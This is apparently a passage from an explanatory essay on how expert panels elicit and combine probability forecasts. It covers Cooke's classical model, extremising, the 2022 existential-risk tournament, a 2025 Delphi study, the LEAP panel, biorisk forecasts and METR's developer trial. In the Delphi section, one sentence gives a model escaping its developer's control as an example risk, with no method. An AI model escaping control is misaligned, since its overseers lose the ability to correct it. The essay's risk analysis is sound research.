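Panels that collect ranges also have to choose how to average them, and the simplest method, averaging the limits, can go badly wrong. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and overlaps neither. Averaging the two probability distributions instead spreads the probability over both ranges. In 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, averaging the limits produced ranges so overconfident that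 a statistical test would reject them.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

Some forecasters extremise the pooled probability, which means moving it further from 50%. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that favours an event by 7 to 3. Each then estimates 70%, so any average of their estimates is also 70%. Someone who had seen all five pieces would multiply the odds and get $(7/3)^5 \approx 69$ to 1, or 98.6%. If all five people had read the same report, 70% would be right. Extremising is a compromise between these cases. It raises the pooled odds to a power $a$ greater than 1, so with $a = 2$ the 70% becomes 84%.

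Jonathan Baron and colleagues give a further reason in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). A person who should say 2% can err downwards by only two percentage points but upwards by many more, so random error pulls the mean towards 50% but affects the median much less.

The evidence for extremising comes from the American intelligence tournaments. Ville Satopää and colleagues, in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), tested an extremised geometric mean of odds on forecasts by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several widely used averages. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that extremising helped ordinary teams far more than teams of superforecasters, who already shared their information. This fits the explanation that extremising compensates for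 unshared information, and suggests that a panel which has discussed its evidence thoroughly needs little of it.

For AI catastrophe, it is unclear whether extremising should raise or lower the estimate. Pushing the panel's 1.6% away from 50% with $a = 2$ lowers it to 0.026%, but 50% is a strange starting point for a rare disaster. If all five experts had started from a base rate of 0.1% and then found separate evidence of danger, the organiser should push away from 0.1%, and the same calculation gives 21%, which is 800 times as high. Since AI experts mostly read the same papers and argue about them in public, it is probably safer not to extremise at all.

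### Cooke's classical model

All these averages weight the experts equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst does or soon will. For each seed question, an expert gives three values that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true answer. These values divide the range of possible answers into four bins. If her probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into the bins in the proportions $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$.

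Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formulas. After $N$ seed questions, the analyst finds the share $s_k$ of true answers that fell into each bin and calculates the mismatch

$$2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, this number roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The **statistical accuracy** score is the chance of a mismatch at least this large. A score near zero means the expert's probabilities are very hard to reconcile with the answers.

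The **information** score is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, then extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the share of this interval that bin $k$ covers, the score is the average of $\sum p_k \ln(p_k/r_k)$ over the questions. An expert who spreads their belief evenly over the interval scores zero.

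An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose weighted combination scores best on the seed questions. According to Cooke, the cut-off is needed for experts to get their best long-run score by stating what they believe. A typical study has only about ten seed questions, which is too few to count as the long run.

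Suppose Ingrid and Paul estimate how many ransomware attacks hospitals reported last year in each of ten countries. To keep the arithmetic simple, each gives the same three values for every country. All ten true answers lie between 10 and 110.

| | Ingrid | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% values | 25, 30, 40 | 10, 30, 110 |
| True answers in each bin | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 5, 0 |
| Mismatch | 15.0 | 2.1 |
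| Statistical accuracy | 0.0018 | 0.55 |
| Information | 1.63 | 0.22 |
| Product | 0.0029 | 0.12 |
| Share of the weight | 2.4% | 97.6% |

Ingrid's answers are seven times as informative as Paul's, but six of the ten true answers fell outside her ranges, and his accuracy score is about 300 times hers. With an accuracy cut-off of 0.05, she would get no weight. Paul's score is a little lower because he was too cautious, since a 90% range should miss about one time in ten. If one true answer had been above his top value, his accuracy score would have been 0.68.

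The weights matter most for extreme outcomes. If the two experts repeat their earlier values for an eleventh country, the chance of more than 100 attacks there is 6% with equal weights and 10% with performance weights.

### Do the weights beat equal ones?

In the first 45 professional studies, Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights 44 times. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, that comparison scored the weights with the model's own formula, on the same questions used to set them. A fair test needs new questions, but the true values of the quantities that panels are convened to estimate seldom become known.

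Colson and Cooke therefore split the seed questions in 33 later studies. They set the weights on about 80% of the questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten questions has 45 such splits. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about once in a thousand times. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the count to 42 of 49 studies.

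On the held-out questions in those 49 studies, statistical accuracy averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Performance weights still had the better combined score, because their narrower ranges made the combined forecasts much more informative. An engineer choosing between two designs may accept lower statistical accuracy for a narrower range, but a regulator who mainly fears overconfidence may not.

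Performance weights also do better on measures other than the model's own formula, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Cooke and colleagues compared single best estimates for 570 quantities. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted combination, and 1.46 times the error of an equally weighted combination of the full distributions. Most of the gain therefore came from combining distributions instead of medians, which needs no seed questions. The weights reduced the error by a further factor of only about 1.13, and the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights.

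Other researchers have found weaker evidence for performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Using the same method, Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies in 2008, but none across 40 studies the next year.

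Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combined estimate is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The new combination gives tails a 32% chance, and the analyst then tests it on the tail that was removed. Removing a head makes the combination underestimate heads in the same way. This bias is real, but the example also shows that such weights are fragile, since removing one toss changed them so much. Cooke also found that many of Lin and Cheng's scores didn't match the published ones, and for some of their studies he couldn't tell which data they had used.

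Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubted that anyone can measure expertise well enough to justify unequal weights. Cooke answered in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had ignored a large body of public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe replied in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence can decide the matter.

Tournament data also leave it unclear whether performance weights improve a group's forecasts. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018) applied Cooke's weights to a group of strong forecasters who had used the IDEA protocol on geopolitical questions. The weights improved the group's Brier score slightly, but the difference was not significant, and the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them.

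The cut-off may be part of the problem. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions. The optimised cut-off gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, and on new questions the result was little or no better than equal weights. Without a cut-off, performance weights reduced the error by 13 to 19%. Some of the simulated experts were badly miscalibrated by design, so real panels may gain less.

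The best evidence that some experts are better than others comes from a test by Cooke and colleagues, who randomly reassigned each panel's answers to imaginary experts, 1,000 times per study. If differences in score were only luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffles, whereas chance would produce only two or three such studies. Skill at stating uncertainty therefore persists from one seed question to the next. The test can't show whether it also persists from seed questions to the quantity that the panel was set up to estimate.

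### Seed questions for AI risk

Good seed questions come from the experts' own field. In a 1988 experiment by Cooke, Max Mendel and Wim Thijs, experienced and inexperienced participants did about equally well on general-knowledge questions, but the experienced participants did much better on questions from their own subject. For AI, seed questions could cover benchmark results, incident counts and adoption figures. An analyst might ask what OpenAI's next model will score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, how many incidents a public database will add next quarter, or what share of American firms will report using AI in the next official survey.

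The questions should be about figures that nobody has published yet, because AI researchers see important benchmark results within hours. Each question also needs care over details such as the harness. Incident counts can rise simply because more people report incidents.

A set of benchmark questions may also contain much less evidence than it seems. If a new model is unexpectedly strong, it will beat expectations on every test, and a well-calibrated expert will miss ten questions because of one surprise. Calleo found the same problem in three studies of political violence and oil markets, where 18 to 21 related seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. By Calleo's formula, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.5, the whole set can't carry more information than about seven independent questions, however many it contains. An analyst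 would do better with two or three benchmarks and a mixture of prices, court cases, survey results and incident reports.

A year of surprises could leave the whole panel with poor scores. This happened in one of the studies of political violence, where all 15 experts scored below 0.001 for statistical accuracy. The optimised combination still gave one of them 98.2% of the weight. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights gain much less when even the best expert is inaccurate. In that case the analyst has learned that the panel is overconfident, but has little reason to trust the weights.

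Even a perfect set of seed questions wouldn't test the skill needed to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The seeds show whether an expert can give a reliable 90% range for a benchmark score. Because the outermost bins each hold 5% of the probability, the seeds can't distinguish an expert whose estimate of 0.1% is right from one who should have said 1%. Benchmark questions also hardly address how dangerous very capable AI would be, although the two sides in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about that as well as about when it would arrive.

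Anyone who uses such weights for rare catastrophes is assuming that skill carries over from common events to rare ones, from months to decades, and from capability to harm. Researchers could test parts of this by setting the weights according to how well experts forecast benchmark scores, then checking whether those weights improve forecasts of ordinary incidents, and then of the financial loss from the worst incident of each year. If the advantage over equal weights shrinks at each step, it is unlikely to hold for catastrophes, which are a much larger step away. The test would need many panels, since it took dozens of studies to detect an advantage even on held-out seed questions.

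Researchers could get an answer sooner from older fields. Scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat used the classical model repeatedly during a long volcanic eruption that began in 1995. Researchers could check whether weights from the seed questions improved forecasts of the volcano's rarer and more dangerous behaviour. If they did, that would support the idea that skill carries over from common events to rare ones, though volcanoes have erupted many times and no AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe.

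Early evidence for weighting experts by performance is discouraging for long-run AI risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy did not correlate with views on long-run risk. If the two are unrelated, performance weights won't move the panel's answer in any consistent direction, but they will make it depend on fewer people. With the five experts who said 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, a method that gives nearly all the weight to one person could produce anything from 0.1% to 50%, depending on who happened to do best on ten questions about benchmarks.

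## What panels have estimated about AI risk, and how accurate they have been

Many of the figures people quote for the chance of extinction from AI come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The evidence that forecasters' short-run accuracy is unrelated to their views on long-run risk comes from that tournament alone. Later panels have considered nearer dates and more specific dangers, and some of their estimates are much higher.

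### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or general catastrophic risk. They worked from June to October 2022, finishing a month before ChatGPT came out. The main questions defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

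Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the institute merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's written arguments before making final revisions to its forecasts. Participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting each other's forecasts.

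These are the median estimates for 2100. In the rows about a single danger, the experts are specialists in that danger.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the gap in percentage points between experts and superforecasters was largest on AI and smallest on nuclear war. But the ratios for extinction were similar, with the AI experts' median about eight times the superforecasters' and the nuclear experts' median about seven times. Much of the gap on AI may therefore come from a general difference in how the groups think about remote disasters. Consistent with this, people who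 gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks.

It is easy to quote these numbers without making clear which group gave them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* attributes an estimate of roughly 3% for extinction from AI to "forecasters" in the tournament. That was the AI experts' median, about eight times the figure given by the people with proven forecasting records.

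Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that the two groups would converge on good predictions. Several participants later blamed the format. One wrote in a comment on the institute's announcement that a single forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes, and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the details had been forgotten. This participant had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous. Another participant doubted that written comment threads could have handled such complex subjects.

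A better format would probably have helped people understand one another, but there is good reason to doubt it would have closed the gap. The 2023 adversarial collaboration gave participants regular calls and far more time for each question, yet the Forecasting Research Institute found the two sides still at 20% and 0.12% at the end.

The expert medians also depend heavily on who took part and who stayed. According to another comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the most serious risks to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that experts who agree to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which would raise their estimates.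 Nobody has tested this, but it is a good reason not to read 3% as the view of AI experts in general.

The superforecasters don't represent all good forecasters either. Another commenter pointed to Samotsvety, a team that has done very well in forecasting contests, and to the forecasting platform Metaculus. Both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this is a tiny sample from a close-knit community. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and understood it better, but warned that the two sets of questions were hard to compare.

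Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This seems to be a reason to trust the lower figures, if reciprocal scoring, which measures that skill, identifies careful thinkers. The case for those figures would be much stronger if the same participants had also predicted events more accurately.

### What the resolved questions showed

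By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Those 38 questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
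|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. How bad this looks depends on how independent the four results were. Suppose that a well-calibrated forecaster gives, for many quantities, the chance of a result at least as high as the one that later occurs. Those chances should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Four independent ones would average 9.7% or less about once in a thousand times, and 24.6% or less about once in 25 times. But all four results depended on how fast AI models improved. If they amounted to a single surprise, the figures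 become about one in ten and one in four, which would be poor luck and little more. The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. (The table gives figures for groups, so the calculation is only approximate.)

It is hard to conclude from the superforecasters' 9.7% that their low estimate of extinction risk must be wrong too, because the experts did worse on other resolved questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

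On these questions, the experts expected faster progress in their own fields than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. General enthusiasm for one's own field could explain this pattern, though the AI experts may still have had some special insight.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

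Yet individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. A rule that predicts no change will do well on such questions, but it would have failed badly on the four about AI. The result is therefore only weak evidence that forecasters add nothing when conditions are changing fast, which is when a government most needs them.

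The group medians did better than individuals by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that they also beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Someone who wants a forecast of an ordinary AI statistic for next year should probably start by extending the trend, then ask a panel whether there is any reason to depart from it.

The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero. The test could hardly have detected a connection, so the result is poor evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant to existential risk, though it is sometimes read that way. According to the tournament report, the participants who were most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. People who make similar short-run forecasts will get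 similar scores, however much they disagree about extinction. In addition, most of the 38 questions were not about AI.

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, and the groups differ more on some of them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Having Bostrom as the judge will make the question easy to resolve, but the answer will partly depend on what he means by "artificial general intelligence".

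### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The Delphi study that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025 asked about the next five years. Its estimates were far higher than those from the tournament, which asked mainly about the end of the century.

Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts rated the severity only of those in which they claimed expertise. The number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to September 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody would take further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments would make "pragmatic" efforts.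 In later rounds, the questionnaire came with their earlier answers filled in.

The panel's average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome without further measures was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five risks the panel rated most severe overall, with figures from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
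|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 5 to 10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth. The last column is also hard to interpret, because the researchers described the "pragmatic" measures only briefly and each expert may have imagined a different set. Anyone asked to estimate the same risk with and without sensible precautions will naturally give a lower number with them, so the drop doesn't show that any particular measure would work.

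### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophic" covered a very wide range of outcomes. The full scale had ten types of harm, and these are the definitions of the top two levels for three of them.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse, or permanent authoritarian rule |

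On this scale, an AI-assisted epidemic that kills 900,000 people is severe, while a fraud wave that costs $100 billion and kills nobody is catastrophic. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths are equivalent to over $10 trillion, more than a hundred times the financial threshold. The catastrophic level covers losses smaller than those from Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion, as well as human extinction.

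The financial thresholds also have two practical problems. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the lower limit of "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the level below unchanged, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to choose. The second problem is that if an expert added up losses over the whole period, harm of $20 billion a year would still reach the new limit by 2030.

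The researchers acknowledge most of this. They write that the thresholds may not be equivalent, that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to picture, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. They describe the figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

The public versions of the result are less careful. The University of Queensland (2026) told journalists that, unless something changed, the odds were at least one in ten that over a million people would die, losses would pass $100 billion, or democracy and civil rights would collapse worldwide. The "or" makes this a fair summary, but many readers will remember the deaths. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that a 10% chance over five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks for managing risk, and MIT Sloan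 describes the risks as far above standard thresholds. For this, the paper cites two sources on guidelines from the US Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers. Both agencies run dams, which engineers can inspect and which have a long record of failures. Comparing their thresholds with a panel's average belief about ten kinds of harm treats very different kinds of number as the same.

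The answer format could also have raised the estimates. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people who divide probability among several categories tend to start from an even split and adjust too little. With five levels, an even split puts 20% on catastrophe, which is close to the highest figures in the study. This doesn't prove that the experts made the error, since their answers leaned towards the more severe levels and varied between risks. Researchers could test this by splitting the top level in two, for example at 100 million deaths, and giving the new scale to half of a panel. If the two new levels together received much more probability than the old one, the format would explain part of the result.

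### The chance of at least one catastrophe

The experts judged each risk separately, and nobody asked them for the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would happen. Their answers allow a wide range. At one extreme, the events are nested, so that whenever any risk becomes catastrophic, dangerous capabilities do too. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 21.5%. At the other, the events are independent. If the 13 risks that are above 10% but not in the table each have a chance of exactly 10%, the result is

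$$1 - 0.785 \times 0.790 \times 0.820 \times 0.834 \times 0.872 \times 0.9^{13} \approx 91\%$$

The remaining six risks would raise it a little further. The researchers warn against reading their results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because the outcomes are probably correlated. That is reasonable, but strong correlation would also mean that several risks tend to turn catastrophic together. The 18 probabilities add up to at least 220%, so the expected number of risks that turn catastrophic by 2030 is at least 2.2, whatever the correlation. If the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 21.5%, the average number in worlds that have any must be about ten ($2.2 / 0.215 \approx 10$). If the chance is 50%, the average is still more than four.

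The headings certainly overlap, because one disaster can fall under several of them. An AI-designed bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and experts might also blame competition between developers and weak regulation for it. But it would be hard to count it as a catastrophe of false information or unemployment as well. Anyone who accepts the 18 figures therefore has to believe either that some AI catastrophe by 2030 is quite likely, or that a catastrophe, if it happens, will fall under many headings at once. An expert who finds both implausible should lower some of the estimates. The organisers could have shown panellists what their estimates implied between rounds, much as a SHELF facilitator shows experts a fitted curve.

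Vasco Grilo raised a different problem in a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), in which Peter Slattery announced the study he had helped to lead. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered every cause of harm and not just AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, and might only have become associated with them because people now use it for almost everything. This is a strong objection to some of the estimates. For example, criminals who would have stolen $100 billion anyway may use AI to write their emails, and the study doesn't say whether all of that loss counts as harm from AI. The objection is weaker for a risk such as a model escaping its developer's control, which could not happen without AI.

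The researchers report that their figures agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a very forgiving standard, since an estimate of 21.5% would agree with one as low as about 2%. They attribute the tournament's much lower estimates for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, to its definition of a catastrophe, which required around 800 million deaths, 800 times as many as theirs.

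The researchers list further reasons for caution. The panel consisted of specialists without known forecasting records. Some had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Asking experts only about their own areas could also have raised the estimates, since people often choose to study the dangers that concern them most. The study is still useful as a record of which dangers such specialists rank highest, although the ranking depends on the method. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all 272 chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth by severity, as rated by the people who knew most about it.

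### AI and biological risk

A narrower question avoids many of these problems. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Bridget Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025.

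The median expert put the existing risk at 0.3% a year, and forecast that this would rise to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. If governments also required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and the most capable models stayed proprietary with strong protection against misuse, the median forecast fell to 0.4%.

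Most of the experts expected AI to match a team of leading virologists only after 2030. OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, and the model matched such a team when the institute and the non-profit SecureBio compared them. They were wrong by at least five years about something close to their own field.

This is the clearest case so far of a conditional AI risk forecast whose condition came true. Taken literally, it means the median expert should have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% within months. However, the experts gave the 1.5% figure when they thought the capability was years away, and they may have imagined a world in which AI was also much better at everything else. When the result came early, some may have decided that the test measured less than they had supposed. Only a second survey of the same people would show how many revised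 the 1.5% and how many revised their opinion of the test.

The conditional estimate is still untested. At 1.5% a year, the chance of such an epidemic within five years is about 7%, so five years without one would be the most likely outcome even if the experts were right. The 0.4% estimate with safeguards is no easier to check, and it depends on the best models staying proprietary. It would no longer apply if anyone released a non-proprietary model with the same abilities.

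### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 because a single survey can't show whether experts learn from surprises. LEAP repeatedly surveys several hundred computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI company employees, and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. The questions are mostly about AI progress and adoption, and many will have known answers within a few years, so the institute should eventually be able to score the same people many times.

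In the April and May 2026 wave, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

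A headline saying that experts expect general intelligence by 2050 would misread this. The date applies only if the panel does come to agree this century. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance that agreement would then come by 2050 gives about 40%, so the median expert thinks it more likely than not that the date will pass without it. (Medians of separate questions don't have to multiply exactly, but the result should be roughly right.)

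The superforecasters' date for general intelligence is slightly earlier than the experts'. In 2022 the superforecasters were much more sceptical than the experts about AI progress, so they seem to have taken the surprises of the past few years seriously. But the two panels had different members and answered different questions, and an earlier date for general intelligence doesn't imply a higher estimate of extinction risk.

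LEAP does not yet have a long record of scored forecasts, but early signs suggest that experts are still making the old error. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute writes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Those forecasts are still open, and a slowdown before they close could prove the experts right.

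### When the experts expected too much

Experts don't always underestimate AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Joel Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial METR ran in early 2025 to test whether AI made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task, and asked outside experts to forecast the effect.

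| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers beforehand | 24% less |
| Estimate by the developers afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

Tasks with AI took about twice as long as the outside experts' forecasts implied. The 95% interval for the measured result ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown might have been slight, but even the lower end was far from any of the forecasts. In their second estimate, made just after they had done the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time. This is perhaps the most worrying result for anyone who assesses AI risk, because experts who estimate how much a model would help an attacker often rely on similar impressions from people who have tried it.

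The trial covered 16 people using early-2025 tools on code they knew very well, so it doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general. In February 2026 METR reported on a second trial with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR regards these newer figures as unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The tasks where AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing from the study. The experts had forecast a saving of almost 40% for early 2025. That may have become realistic for some developers a year later, but by then METR could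 no longer find enough people willing to work without AI to measure it properly.

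## Checklists and what they correct

The programmers in METR's first trial still believed that AI had saved them time just after it had slowed them down. Using a checklist takes little effort and might catch errors of this kind. Checklists are well known for their success in aviation and surgery, where people use them mainly to avoid forgetting a step. Changing what an expert believes is harder, and there is much less evidence that a checklist can do it.

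### Checklists against forgetting

In October 1935 a prototype Boeing bomber crashed just after take-off because its crew forgot to release a lock on the controls. Army pilots then drew up short lists of steps to check before take-off and landing. Such lists help only when crews use them. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on leaving Detroit with its flaps in the wrong position, killing 156 people. The crew had not gone through the checklist that would have revealed the mistake.

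Surgeons have studied checklists on a much larger scale. Surgical teams use the World Health Organization's 19-item list to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reports the results of introducing it at eight hospitals in eight countries. The next large test came in Ontario, where the health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals before and after they started using checklists.

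| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The checklist may still have saved some lives there, since the 95% interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. But the interval excludes anything like the near-halving in the first study.

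Perhaps some teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without making the checks. Almost all the large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, which Lucian Leape of Harvard found hard to believe, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Or perhaps these hospitals were already making most of the checks. Results from other countries fit this second explanation. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies and found no significant fall in deaths in any developed country, but significant falls in three-quarters of the studies from developing ones. Among the original eight hospitals, deaths fell significantly only in Jordan and the Philippines.

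Most of the 25 studies were weak, and many hospitals trained their teams when they introduced the list. The two randomised trials were more encouraging. In the Norwegian trial, surgical units started using the list in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. In the Indian trial, which had 700 patients, 5.7% died with the checklist and 10% without it. So the surgical checklist probably works where teams are leaving out steps and use it properly.

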